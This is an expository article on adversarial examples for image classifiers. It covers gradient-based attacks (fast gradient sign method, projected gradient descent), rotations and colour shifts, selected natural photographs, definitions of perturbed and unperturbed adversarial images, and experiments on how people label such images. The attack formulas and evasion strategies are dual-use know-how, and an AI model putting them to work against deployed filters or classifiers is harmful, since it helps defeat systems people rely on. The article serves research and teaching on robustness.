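# Adversarial images with and without perturbation: when people see one class and a network sees another

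## How a small change makes a network misclassify an image

An adversarial example is an image that people assign to one class and a neural network assigns to another. The best-known ones start as ordinary photographs that a network classifies correctly. A researcher adds a pattern of changes too faint for a person to notice, and the network then assigns the image to a different class. It is less clear whether the change is necessary. Networks might also misclassify unaltered images in this way, and there might be whole sources of images on which they confuse two classes that people can tell apart. Understanding how the small change causes the error makes both possibilities easier to judge.

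### What an image classifier computes

A digital colour image is a list of numbers, with one value each for red, green and blue at every pixel. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, the list has 150,528 entries. Each is a whole number from 0 to 255, which programmers often rescale to between 0 and 1. A classifier is a network that takes this list and assigns a probability to each of a fixed set of classes. Its prediction is the class with the highest probability.

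Between the pixels and the probabilities lie the layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers coming into it by weights, adds up the products and applies some simple bend to the sums, for instance replacing every negative number with zero. The last layer produces one score per class, z₁ to z_k, and a function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_k))

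The ratio between two classes' probabilities depends only on the difference between their scores, and it grows exponentially with that difference. A class that leads another by 5 points is about 148 times as probable.

Training sets the network's weights, which start out random. A program runs the network on images that people have already labelled and measures its error with a loss, L. The loss is usually the cross-entropy, −log p(y | x), where x is the image and y its correct class. It is zero when the network gives the correct class probability 1, and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The backpropagation algorithm then calculates, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. The list of these rates is the gradient. The program moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over a very large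 number of images.

Training uses backpropagation to fit a network's weights to its training images. With the weights held fixed, the same calculation gives the gradient with respect to the pixels, written ∇L. This gradient contains 150,528 rates of change, one for each pixel value, and takes roughly as much computation as a single training step. An attack uses the gradient to alter an image until the network misclassifies it.

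### The discovery in 2013

A perturbation is a change computed to alter a network's prediction and added to an existing image. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest perturbation r that makes a network classify an image x + r as a chosen wrong class l, while keeping every pixel value within its legal range. Solving this exactly is hard for a deep network, so they approximated the solution. They used a standard optimisation routine to minimise c|r| + L(x + r, l), a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for class l, and adjusted the constant c until the network predicted l with r still small.

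The method worked on every network and every image that Szegedy and colleagues tried. One of the networks was AlexNet, then a leading classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They published a random selection of perturbed photographs, all of which AlexNet classified as ostriches. The average distortion across 64 such images was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 steps of brightness.

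The direction of a change to an image matters far more than its size. This was tested on MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. Perturbations designed to fool one network, with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel, reduced its accuracy to zero. The same network still classified 51% of the digits correctly after random noise with a standard deviation of 1 had made them hardly readable.

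It was unclear why such directions existed. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might be extremely rare but densely scattered, like the rational numbers among the reals, so that a test set almost never contains one, yet almost every test image has one next to it. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)* (2014) records that David Choi, at a Carnegie Mellon University reading group in November 2014, wondered whether the effect might be a generic one in spaces with very many dimensions. The explanation that caught on a month later also centres on the number of dimensions, but the argument is different.

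### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, blamed the vulnerability on networks being too linear, where earlier speculation had blamed their extreme nonlinearity. The argument starts from the simplest classifier there is, one that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_n x_n

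A linear classifier multiplies each input x_i by a weight w_i and adds the results to get a score. A positive score means class A, and a negative one means class B. An attacker who can change each input by at most ε raises the score most by adding ε where the weight is positive and subtracting ε where it is negative. The score then rises by ε·m·n, where m is the average absolute weight and n is the number of inputs. For a given m, this increase is proportional to n, even though no single pixel changes by more than ε.

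Let n be 150,528, m be 0.01, and ε be 4/255, a change of four brightness steps that nobody would notice in a photograph. The perturbation then lowers the score by 150,528 × 0.01 × 4/255, or about 23.6. Suppose the score started at +10, which the usual conversion turns into a probability of 99.995% for class A. After the perturbation the score is −13.6, and the probability of class A is about one in 800,000. Random changes of the same size have much less effect, as in the MNIST noise result, because their contributions mostly cancel. If every weight has magnitude 0.01 and each pixel goes up or down by 4/255 with equal probability, the typical shift is about 0.06, smaller by a factor of 388, the square root of n.

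The effect would disappear if the average weight m shrank in proportion to 1/n as the number of inputs n grew, but this does not happen in trained models. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell threes from sevens with an error rate of 1.6%. A perturbation given by the signs of the classifier's weights raised the error rate to 99%. They used an ε of 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, which is plainly visible, but people can still read the digits easily.

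A deep network is not linear, of course. But its designers build it from pieces that are linear or nearly so, because such networks are easier to train, and close to any given image the loss is therefore roughly a linear function of the pixels:

L(x + η) ≈ L(x) + ∇L · η

Here ∇L plays the part that w played above, and the same reasoning gives the best perturbation η at once. Move every pixel value by ε, upwards where the gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative:

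x' = x + ε·sign(∇L)

This is the fast gradient sign method. It takes one gradient calculation, and afterwards the program clips any value that has left the range from 0 to 255. How large each entry of the gradient is makes no difference, only its sign, since under a limit on each pixel separately there is no reason to use less than the full allowance anywhere. (A later variant, described in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), uses the gradient itself in place of its sign.)

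*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* gives the best-known example, a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier of the time, classified the original as "panda" with a probability of 57.7%. One step of the fast gradient sign method, with ε at 0.007 (about the smallest difference an 8-bit image file can store), changed the prediction to "gibbon" at 99.3%. The two images look the same to a person. Given the perturbation alone as an image, the network classified it as "nematode" at 8.2%. The perturbation has its effect only when combined with the photograph for which it was computed, and is not a faint picture of a gibbon laid over the panda.

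If the linear account is correct, moving an image steadily along an adversarial direction should carry it into a wrong class and keep it there. Goodfellow and colleagues traced such lines for an MNIST network and found long unbroken stretches of misclassification, with scores that rose and fell almost linearly. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that adversarial images lie in rare, isolated pockets.

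### Repeated steps and projected gradient descent

A single large step can go beyond the range where the linear approximation is accurate. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, took many small steps instead, recomputing the gradient after each one. At each step they changed every pixel value by one brightness level, and if a value was then more than ε from the original, they set it back to that limit. For an ε of 8, they took ten steps.

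Kurakin and colleagues compared the two methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with Inception v3, a successor to GoogLeNet. The single-step method halved accuracy at the smallest ε they tried, 2 out of 255, and accuracy then fell little further until ε passed 32. Above that it sank towards zero, but the perturbation was also making the images hard for people to recognise, so those errors prove little. Repeated steps caused more errors with finer changes, up to an ε of about 48. In later experiments they kept ε to 16 or below, where people see slight noise or nothing. Many of the perturbed images were still misclassified after being printed on an office printer and photographed with a phone.

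The general form of the repeated attack is projected gradient descent:

x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α·sign(∇L(x_t)) )

The step size is α, and Π is projection, which moves the image back to the nearest permitted point whenever a step takes it outside the limit. (The attack climbs the loss, so "ascent" would be the better word, but the name comes from descending on the negative of the loss.) Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wanted a strong standard attack for adversarial training, which trains a network on perturbed images computed against it as it learns. They started the procedure from random points within the limit around an image, as many as 100,000 times for a single image. The runs ended at perturbations that were far apart but had almost the same loss. From this they conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients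 alone would do much better.

The conjecture is empirical. An attack of this kind can show that a damaging perturbation exists, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists. Mądry and colleagues also found that some successful perturbations pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, and that agreement with this gradient weakened as the perturbations grew. The linear account does not predict either result. Linearity seems to explain why small perturbations are so easy to find, but to explain less about how a network behaves farther from the original image.

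### Norm bounds, and what the attacker knows and wants

The norm bound ε limits the size of a perturbation, which can be measured in several ways. Most work uses the max norm, written ℓ∞, which is the largest change to any one pixel value. The ℓ2 norm, which Szegedy and colleagues minimised, is the ordinary length of the perturbation, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The ℓ0 norm counts how many pixels changed, regardless of how much. A perturbation kept small under ℓ∞ looks like a faint haze over the whole picture, while one kept small under ℓ0 looks like a handful of glaring dots.

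Well over fifty papers on defences had adopted much the same rules by the time Gilmer, Adams and colleagues published *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). The attacker receives an image drawn at random from the data, may add any perturbation within the bound, and succeeds if the network misclassifies the result. The attacker's knowledge of the network varies. A white-box attack uses full knowledge of the target network, including its weights. Every method described so far is white-box, because computing the gradient requires the weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit images and see the network's answers, perhaps only a limited number of times. NIST, the American standards agency, still uses this division in its taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), which classes both kinds as "evasion attacks".

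An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong class. The panda is an example, because the method pushed the image away from "panda" without aiming for "gibbon". A targeted attack succeeds only if the network gives one particular class, as with the ostriches. Here the attacker computes the loss for the desired class and changes the image to lower it, so the plus sign in the formula becomes a minus. Kurakin and colleagues preferred targeted attacks on ImageNet because many of its classes are so similar that an untargeted attack may only swap one breed of sled dog for another. They aimed for the class to which the network had assigned the lowest probability, which made the network classify dogs as aeroplanes.

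An attacker without access to a network's weights can craft an image that fools a different network and try it on the target. The image transfers if a network that played no part in making or selecting it misclassifies it. Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer by splitting the 60,000 MNIST training images in half and training a network of the same design on each half. Transfer was far from automatic and depended heavily on the size of the perturbation. The perturbed digits all fooled the first network, but only 5.9% fooled the second, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same strength. When the perturbations were scaled up from about 0.06 to 0.1, the second network misclassified 43% of the perturbed digits, compared with 2.7% of digits with equally strong noise.

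Different networks also tend to assign the same wrong class to an adversarial image. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial digits with a deep network and tested them on a shallow linear classifier. On the digits that both misclassified, the linear classifier gave the same wrong class as the deep network 84.6% of the time. For a third model, designed not to respond linearly, the figure was 54.3%. They suggested that networks trained for the same task learn similar weights, and so are vulnerable to changes in the same directions, but they did not claim that this explains every shared mistake. The shared errors make transfer important beyond security, because an error that several separately trained networks make is unlikely to be a quirk of any one of them.

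### The label comes from the starting image

In all these experiments, researchers need a correct label for the perturbed image to tell whether the network is wrong, but they rarely have a person look at it. They usually copy the original photograph's label, assuming that such a tiny change doesn't alter the class, so an altered photograph of a panda is still labeled "panda". Goodfellow and colleagues, writing about adversarial training, called this a "heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points". It lets a program generate a million adversarial examples overnight and count the errors without anyone checking the images.

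Whether the original image's label can safely be copied to the changed image depends on the bound. For a photograph changed by at most 4/255 per pixel, it is hard to imagine the label becoming wrong. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested this on MNIST, where researchers commonly allow each pixel to change by 0.3 or 0.4 on a 0-to-1 scale. For each of 100 test digits, they searched for the nearest image that a person would read as a different digit, starting from training examples of other digits, shifted and rotated slightly to line up. An attempt succeeded if more than 70% of the human judges agreed on a new label. The automatic search succeeded for 21% of the digits within a bound of 0.3 and 37% within 0.4. When people made the changes by hand, 88% succeeded at 0.4. One network came with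 a mathematical proof that, for 87% of test digits, no change within 0.4 could alter its correct prediction. The proof was valid, but the network agreed with the human judges on only 12% of the handmade images, because the changes had altered which digit people saw.

Norms match human vision poorly. Gilmer and colleagues point out that sliding a photograph sideways by one pixel is a large change under any norm, though a person would barely notice it. Other changes are small under a norm but obvious to a person. A better measure of distance would be hard to find, because it would have to solve the classification problem itself. Tramèr and colleagues prove this for a distance that always puts images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, since any new image could then take the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

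An adversarial image made without a starting image has no existing label to copy, so someone has to establish what it shows. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest in which attackers could submit any image that clearly showed a bird or a bicycle. A panel of people judged every submission, and an attack counted only if they all agreed on which of the two it showed and the network confidently chose the other.

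## What counts as an image without a perturbation

In the bird-or-bicycle contest of Brown and colleagues, attackers could obtain images by any method, including adding computed noise to a photograph, rotating it, or trying one photograph after another until the network got one wrong. Brown and colleagues call this last method "guess-and-check". It alters no pixels, but the attacker uses the network's answers to choose the image. Published definitions disagree on whether such an image counts as unperturbed.

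### Three sets of images

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, start from an oracle, an idealised human judge. The oracle o takes an image x and returns its correct class, o(x). It covers only a set O of images that look realistic to people, whereas the classifier f returns a class for any grid of pixels, television static included. (In practice their oracle was a majority vote of five paid workers.) An unrestricted adversarial example is any realistic image on which the two disagree:

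A_u = { x in O : f(x) ≠ o(x) }

This formula has no starting image and no limit on perturbation size. Restricting x to O excludes static, which has no human label to compare with the network's.

For norm-bounded examples Song and colleagues add a set T of test images and a bound ε:

A_p = { x in O : some x' in T has ‖x − x'‖ ≤ ε and f(x') = o(x') = o(x) ≠ f(x) }

The chain at the end states three conditions: the network classified the original x' correctly, people see the same class in both images, and the network misclassifies the new one. The panda image that the network labeled a gibbon meets all three. Every member of A_p is a realistic image with f(x) ≠ o(x), so A_p is a subset of A_u.

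Collins, French and colleagues (2025), in *NatADiff*, define a further set for misclassified natural images. With N for the set of natural images, and in the same notation, their definitions are:

A_N = { x in N : f(x) ≠ o(x) }

A_C = { x + δ : x in N, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, f(x + δ) ≠ o(x + δ) }

A_N is the set of natural adversarial examples, and A_C is a version of the norm-bounded set. A_N is contained in A_C, which is contained in A_u. A natural image that the network misclassifies belongs to A_C because δ may be zero, which is within any bound. Everything in A_C belongs to A_u because A_u keeps the condition that people and the network disagree but drops the condition of closeness. Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) likewise describe misclassified clean images as "adversarial examples with zero perturbation" in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*.

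The nesting fails under Song and colleagues' version of the norm-bounded set. If x and x' are the same image, their chain requires f(x) both to equal o(x) and to differ from it, which is impossible. An ordinary test error therefore falls outside A_p unless another, correctly classified test image lies within ε of it, such as the next frame from a camera on a tripod. The other paper counts ordinary test errors as norm-bounded adversarial examples.

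Membership in A_C also depends heavily on ε. With pixel values between 0 and 1, no two images differ by more than 1 at any pixel, so under the max norm with an ε of 1, every image is a permitted perturbation of every other. These formulas also ignore how an image was made. They compare only finished images, whereas a perturbation in the ordinary sense is something that somebody computed and added. This difference hardly matters for the panda, but most of the harder cases depend on it.

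### Keeping the class and hiding the edit

An attacker who edits a photograph may want people to still see the same class in it, and may also want them not to notice the edit. Writers often conflate these aims. *Improving Visual Quality of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Wavelet-VAE* (Xiang, Liu and Zheng, 2021) adopts Song and colleagues' set A_u as its definition, then adds that the altered image should not look too different from the original, which A_u does not require.

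Real attackers may need to fool a system without needing to hide the change they make. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and must get it past an automatic copyright filter. The stream has to show the match, but viewers will tolerate odd cropping or a film of a television screen. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would need an undetectable change, and found no convincing example.

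A definition that treats the two aims separately appeared in 2025. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, take an original image x with exactly one correct class, which the network f identifies, and an altered version x'. The alteration may be of any kind that a norm bound on the pixels does not describe. Let P_H(y | x) be the share of human annotators who give x the class y, and let R_H(x) be people's rating of how modified x looks. Then x' is an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

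1. argmax_y P_H(y | x) = argmax_y P_H(y | x')
2. f(x') ≠ argmax_y P_H(y | x')
3. |E[R_H(x')] − E[R_H(x)]| ≤ Δ

Condition 1 requires the most common human label to stay the same, and condition 2 requires the network's prediction to differ from that label. Condition 3 limits how noticeable the edit can be. On average, altered images may look at most Δ more or less modified than the originals. Fazlija and colleagues set Δ at 0.2 on their rating scale, and none of the six attacks they tested on people stayed within that limit.

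People rate each image without the original beside it, and the standard is the collection the originals came from. Many ImageNet photographs are old, badly lit and full of compression artefacts, so an altered image with the same flaws can pass. A norm bound also can't capture cases where a person sees at once that two versions of a picture differ but can't tell which one was edited.

Fazlija and colleagues' definition is narrower than A_u. It excludes images generated from scratch, since these have no original. It also excludes photographs that the network already misclassified, because an attacker could otherwise claim success by returning the original unchanged. That rule is sensible for scoring attacks, but the definition then excludes every image without a perturbation. A_u is more useful for studying whether networks fail without a perturbation, with condition 1 as the test of what people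 see.

### Colour shifts and rotations

Hosseini and Poovendran altered the colours of a whole image at once. They described each pixel by its hue (a position on the colour wheel, from 0 to 1), its saturation (the strength of the colour) and its value (the brightness), and then changed the first two by the same amounts everywhere:

x*_H = (x_H + δ_H) mod 1

x*_S = clip(x_S + δ_S, 0, 1)

x*_V = x_V

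The clip function sets any saturation outside the range to the nearest limit. For each image, the attack tried up to 1,000 random pairs of shifts, beginning with almost no change in saturation, and stopped when the network made a mistake. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes, the accuracy of a standard network named VGG16 fell from 93.6% to 5.7%. The accuracy of a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist small perturbations fell from 87.3% to 8.4%.

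A hue shift of one half turns pure red into cyan, which moves all three colour values of a pixel across their entire range. This change is too large for any useful norm bound. The shifted images still belong to A_u if people give them the original label. Hosseini and Poovendran assumed people would, based on a finding from psychology that people name objects by shape more than by colour. That assumption seems safe for horses and lorries, but less so for telling oranges from lemons. A purple horse keeps its class, as condition 1 of Fazlija and colleagues requires, but would probably fail condition 3 because people can tell that the image has been tampered with.

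It is harder to say whether the shift is a perturbation. The attacker adds only two numbers but chooses them by testing shifts on the network, so a long search produces a change computed to alter the prediction. For more than 14% of the images, though, the first random shift of hue was enough. The attacker made that shift before learning anything from the network, and a faulty camera could have produced the same shift.

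Rotation raises the same difficulty with a more familiar change. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, moved the pixel at position (u, v), measured from the centre of the image, to

u' = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu

v' = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv

where θ is the angle of rotation and δu and δv are shifts sideways and up or down. They allowed up to 30 degrees either way and shifts of about a tenth of the image. An ImageNet classifier named ResNet-50 got 76.0% of the upright photographs right. When they rotated each photograph by a random angle, accuracy was 67.9%. When they tried 31 angles on each one and kept any that caused an error, it was 45.0%, and with shifts included in the search, 31.4%.

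Gradients work well for finding pixel perturbations but were of little use for finding rotations and shifts that fool a network. Two hundred gradient steps over angle and shift left ResNet-50's accuracy at 63.1%, whereas choosing the worst of ten random attempts lowered it to 47.8%. The angles that fooled the network were scattered, so it could misclassify an image at one angle and classify it correctly at a slightly larger one. ResNet-50 did no better when Engstrom and colleagues first set the images on a larger black canvas so that nothing was cut off, which suggests that the black corners left by rotation did not cause the errors.

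Even a small rotation, like a one-pixel shift, is large under every norm. But a photographer who tilts the camera produces much the same picture without editing. The misclassified image belongs to A_N if the camera was tilted, but only to A_u if a program rotated it afterwards. Two almost identical images can therefore belong to different sets, and inspecting the pixels may not show which is which.

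### Chosen photographs and steered generators

For *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected unaltered photographs. To find dragonflies for their collection, ImageNet-A, they downloaded 81,413 pictures from iNaturalist, a website where people post and name wildlife. They discarded a picture if either of two ResNet-50 networks classified it correctly in any of ten crops or gave its correct class a probability above 15%, which left 8,925. They then thinned these further to vary the kinds of mistake and chose 80 by hand.

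Each of these photographs belongs to A_N. It is exactly what the camera recorded, so a defence against small perturbations has no perturbation to remove or resist. The collection is still heavily selected, because the network's outputs determined which photographs were kept. Anyone who makes a claim about how often networks fail therefore has to state how the photographs were chosen.

Images steered during their generation are the hardest to categorize. A diffusion model produces a picture by starting from random noise and removing the noise in many small steps. An attacker can add a term s·∇log p(B | x) to each step, where p(B | x) is the probability that the target classifier assigns to the wrong class B, and s sets the strength of the push toward B. The finished picture has no original, so neither Song and colleagues' norm-bounded set nor Fazlija and colleagues' definition applies to it.

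Collins and colleagues compared such pictures with what the same generator produced when nobody steered it. The two were nearly identical, and they conclude that the steering had merely produced a small perturbation by another route. Their explanation, which they offer as a hypothesis, is that the generator pulls the picture towards realistic images while the classifier's gradient pulls it towards the nearest point that the classifier assigns to B. That point usually lies a tiny distance away, as the panda did from "gibbon", so the process settles there. (Their own method aims for visible differences, and its results do diverge from the unsteered versions.)

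One can test a generated image for a perturbation by generating it again without steering (s = 0), keeping everything else the same, and comparing the two images. If the picture barely changes and the error disappears, the original image contains a perturbation, even though nobody added one to an existing photograph. An image generated without steering contains no perturbation by this test, because s is already zero. If the network misclassifies such an image, it is making the same kind of mistake as when it misclassifies a photograph.

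### From single images to a source of images

An isolated mistake on an unaltered photograph is unsurprising, since no classifier is perfect. It would be more surprising to find a whole source of images on which a network makes the same mistake nearly every time. Let D be a distribution, meaning a source that produces images with certain frequencies, such as "photographs of dragonflies taken in this garden". As a working definition, D confuses class A with class B for a network f if

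P( people label x as A ) ≥ 1 − η

P( f(x) = B ) ≥ 1 − ε

for an image x drawn from D, with η and ε both small. (Here ε is a share of images, and has nothing to do with the norm bound.) The images that break one condition or the other make up at most η + ε of the total, so at least 1 − η − ε of D consists of pictures that people label A and the network labels B. If η is 5% and ε is 10%, that is at least 85%.

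The definition should also require that the network be good at telling A from B on ordinary images. Otherwise, a broken network that labels every image B would satisfy the definition for any A, and the distribution would reveal only what a routine test would.

The definition requires all the errors to go to one class, so low accuracy alone does not meet it. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted variety in ImageNet-A, so their shortlist allowed at most 15 images of one class mistaken for the same wrong class. The 1,452 dragonflies on the shortlist must therefore have been mistaken for at least 97 different classes. The network is wrong about nearly all of them, but it assigns no more than about 1% to any single class B.

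### Selection makes the weak version trivial

Without further conditions, confusing distributions are guaranteed to exist. A network with 90% accuracy on 50,000 test images misclassifies 5,000 of them. On images drawn at random from those 5,000, its accuracy is 0%, though nobody has changed a pixel. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits unaltered images and hopes for a mistake. Every defence they surveyed was open to this attack because each made some errors on its test set. They found people doing something similar for fun with Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a picture shows a hot dog. These people fooled the app with a granola bar and a traffic cone.

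The argument also holds for a distribution that keeps producing new images, not only for a fixed list of 5,000 files. If a camera keeps taking pictures of A and the network labels one in a thousand of them B, keeping only those gives an endless supply of new pictures of A that the network labels B. Each one kept requires about a thousand photographs. The same method works for any error rate above zero.

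The argument requires correct labels, but selecting images that the network appears to get wrong concentrates labeling errors. For example, a collection might contain a million photographs tagged A, of which 500 really show B. If the network labels those 500 as B and also mistakes 1,000 others for B, wrong tags make up one in three of the images it labels B, compared with one in 2,000 of the whole collection. Unclear images accumulate in the same way, because pictures that are hard for people tend to be hard for networks too. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore checked their selected images by eye.

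There must also be enough images of class A that the network labels as B. ImageNet's 50,000 validation images cover 1,000 classes, so a network with 90% accuracy makes on average five mistakes per class, and each may be a different wrong class. Nearly all of the 999,000 possible pairs of a true and a wrong class will have no examples, and the pairs with several are likely to be similar breeds of dog. Finding examples of a confusion between classes that nobody would mix up may require a very large pool of photographs, as it did for the dragonflies.

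### Stronger versions of the question

The selection argument proves that every imperfect network fails on some distribution, but it leaves open whether anyone could specify such a distribution without running the network on each image. A description like "sharks lying on sand" would qualify. Collins and colleagues suggest that a network which has learned to recognise sharks by the sea around them might fail on those pictures. A researcher could get the idea for a description from the network's past mistakes, as long as they then took new photographs to fit it and counted all of them. ObjectNet, which *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) contrasts with ImageNet-A, comes close to this procedure because contributors photographed objects under instructions about background, rotation and viewpoint.

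The description has to be short enough for a photographer to follow. Otherwise it could list the 5,000 file names, or give the network's weights and ask for whatever they misclassify, and either would be selection in another form. The rotation experiment gives some idea of how much difference this rule makes. Anyone can follow the description "Rotate each photograph by a random angle of up to 30 degrees", and doing so lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 8 points. Choosing the worst of 31 angles for each photograph lowered it by 31 points, and about three quarters of that drop came from consulting the network.

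Requiring that many networks share a failure is a stronger condition. If separately trained networks each had a 10% error rate and made their mistakes independently, two would share about 500 errors on the 50,000 images, three would share 50, and five would probably share none. Many shared errors therefore suggest a common cause. The clean way to test for one is to measure transfer. ImageNet-A passes a test of this kind, since DenseNet-121, which was not used to select the images, got only about 2% of them right. But low accuracy alone does not show that the networks agree on the wrong class, which the working definition requires.

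The most demanding condition is that a distribution of images must still fool the network after retraining. Gilmer and colleagues point out that any procedure that ignores the defender's network defines a fixed distribution, and that the defender can collect samples from it and train on them. New images from the distribution would then have to fool a network that had already seen thousands of others with their correct labels. This seems to require images that people can easily distinguish from ordinary examples of B but that the network cannot learn to distinguish from those samples. An attacker who can choose a new distribution after every round of training has a far easier task, because the selection argument applies again to each new network.

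Engstrom and colleagues' results illustrate how different these two tasks can be, although their rotated photographs fall well short of a confusing distribution. They trained ResNet-50 on randomly rotated and shifted photographs. Its accuracy on new photographs, transformed at random in the same way, rose from 63.4% to 68.6%, higher than the retrained network's accuracy on upright ones. When they searched again for the worst rotation and shift of each photograph, accuracy was 32.9%, compared with 31.4% before the training.

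## How people label images made to mislead networks

A distribution is confusing only if people reliably see class A in its images, and most experiments on networks assume that they do. Several groups have now shown people images made to mislead networks. People's answers depend on how much the image was changed and on which answers the experimenter allows.

### Perturbed images seen for a fraction of a second

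Perturbations computed against several networks at once tend to fool other networks too, so they might also affect people. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, using ten ImageNet networks, each with an added first layer that blurs the outer parts of the picture roughly as the eye does. They used three pairs of familiar classes: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. Thirty-eight people saw each image for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten flashes of high-contrast noise, then pressed one of two buttons to say which class of the pair the image showed.

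These perturbations, with an ε of 32 out of 255, were large by the standards of the field, and people could see them. As a control, Elsayed and colleagues turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to its image. This keeps the amount and texture of the noise, but the noise no longer fits the picture. The inverted perturbations changed the predictions of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images. People made more mistakes with the upright perturbations than with the inverted ones. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, describe what seems to be the same experiment and report that mistakes increased by 4 to 9 percentage points.

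Elsayed and colleagues tested whether the perturbations steer people towards a particular class or only cause mistakes by covering important features. They took images that showed neither a cat nor a dog, such as an aeroplane, perturbed them towards one of the two, and asked people to choose "cat" or "dog". People chose the target class more than half the time, and the same was true for the other two pairs of classes. Covering features of an aeroplane would give people no reason to prefer "dog", so the perturbations must carry some information that people respond to.

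That is still far from misleading people, who also misread some clean photographs shown for 63 milliseconds. Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the test on cats and dogs with 50 people and no time limit. Even at this large ε, the error rate was only 13.5% with the upright perturbations, compared with 8.9% with the control. They concede that some of the remaining difference may come from noise covering useful parts of the picture.

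Human mistakes are also hard to define, because if the human label decides what an image shows, people as a group can't be wrong about it. Elsayed and colleagues avoided the problem by treating the clean photograph's label as correct, reasoning that people with unlimited time would still generally give that label to the altered version. In effect, they judged hurried people's answers against the answers they expected from unhurried people.

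### A bias at two brightness levels

Veerabadran and colleagues then tested whether perturbations affect people at the sizes normally used in work on networks (ε of 2, 4, 8 or 16), and let people look for as long as they liked. In one experiment, 389 online participants compared two copies of the same photograph, for instance of an omelette, with one copy perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". They had to choose the more cat-like copy in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like copy in others.

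At an ε of 2, people chose the copy that the perturbation predicted on 52% of trials. A network not used to make the perturbations did so on 85.3%. Guessing gives 50%, so the effect on the network was about 18 times as large as the effect on people. The human effect grew with ε and averaged 5 to 7 percentage points above chance across all four values of ε.

Two companion experiments, with 389 and 396 people, also found a bias, but each had an obvious alternative explanation. In one, people compared a cat perturbed to be more cat-like with the same cat perturbed to be less so, and the perturbations might simply have sharpened one and blurred the other. In the other, the control was a mirror image of the perturbation, which distorted the picture less noticeably than the real perturbation did. The omelette experiment avoids both problems, because people chose differently between the same two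 pictures when the question changed, but it has the weakness that the question hardly makes sense.

Elsayed and Mozer (2024), in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, an account written for Google DeepMind, report that participants typically thought their choices were arbitrary and still saw the original class clearly. Veerabadran and colleagues also tested people on classifying single images, who made relatively few errors even at an ε of 16. The bias is good evidence that people and networks share a weak sensitivity to something in the perturbations, but it doesn't change the human label, which is still "omelette" for the omelette image.

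### Larger changes that do alter the human label

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) found perturbations that change what people report seeing. They computed the perturbations against four versions of ResNet-50, one with standard training and three with adversarial training. The 119 online participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of nine buttons (dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect).

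The limit was an ℓ2 norm of 30, with pixel values between 0 and 1. This is small compared with the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs, about 130, but much larger than the changes in the omelette experiment. Spread evenly over 150,528 values, a change of this size moves each value by 30/√150,528, or about 0.077, which is 20 of the 255 brightness levels.

Within this limit, perturbations from the standard network barely affected people. With perturbations from one of the adversarially trained networks, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original class. That figure is hard to interpret alone, because someone who recognised nothing and guessed among the nine choices would also miss the original class 89% of the time. The targeted version of the experiment is more convincing. Gaziv and colleagues perturbed each image towards a class chosen in advance, and people reported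 that class about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Blending in part of a real photograph of the target class, up to the same limit, had no such effect. The disruption was about the same at viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so short viewing time doesn't explain it.

If a perturbation makes a photograph of a dog look like a crab to most people, a network that classifies it as a crab matches their label. Keeping the original label would wrongly count this as an error, as with the handmade digits. Experimenters therefore have to recheck how people label the image whenever the perturbation is this large, especially when it comes from an adversarially trained network.

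### Patterns that people cannot name

Perturbed photographs still show something recognisable, but in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced "fooling images" that they considered totally unrecognisable. Networks still classified these images with 99.99% confidence. Some were made by gradient ascent on the probability of a chosen class, and others by evolutionary algorithms, which alter images at random, keep those that score highest for the class, and repeat. Depending on how the evolutionary algorithm encodes an image, the result looks like coloured static or an abstract design of repeated shapes.

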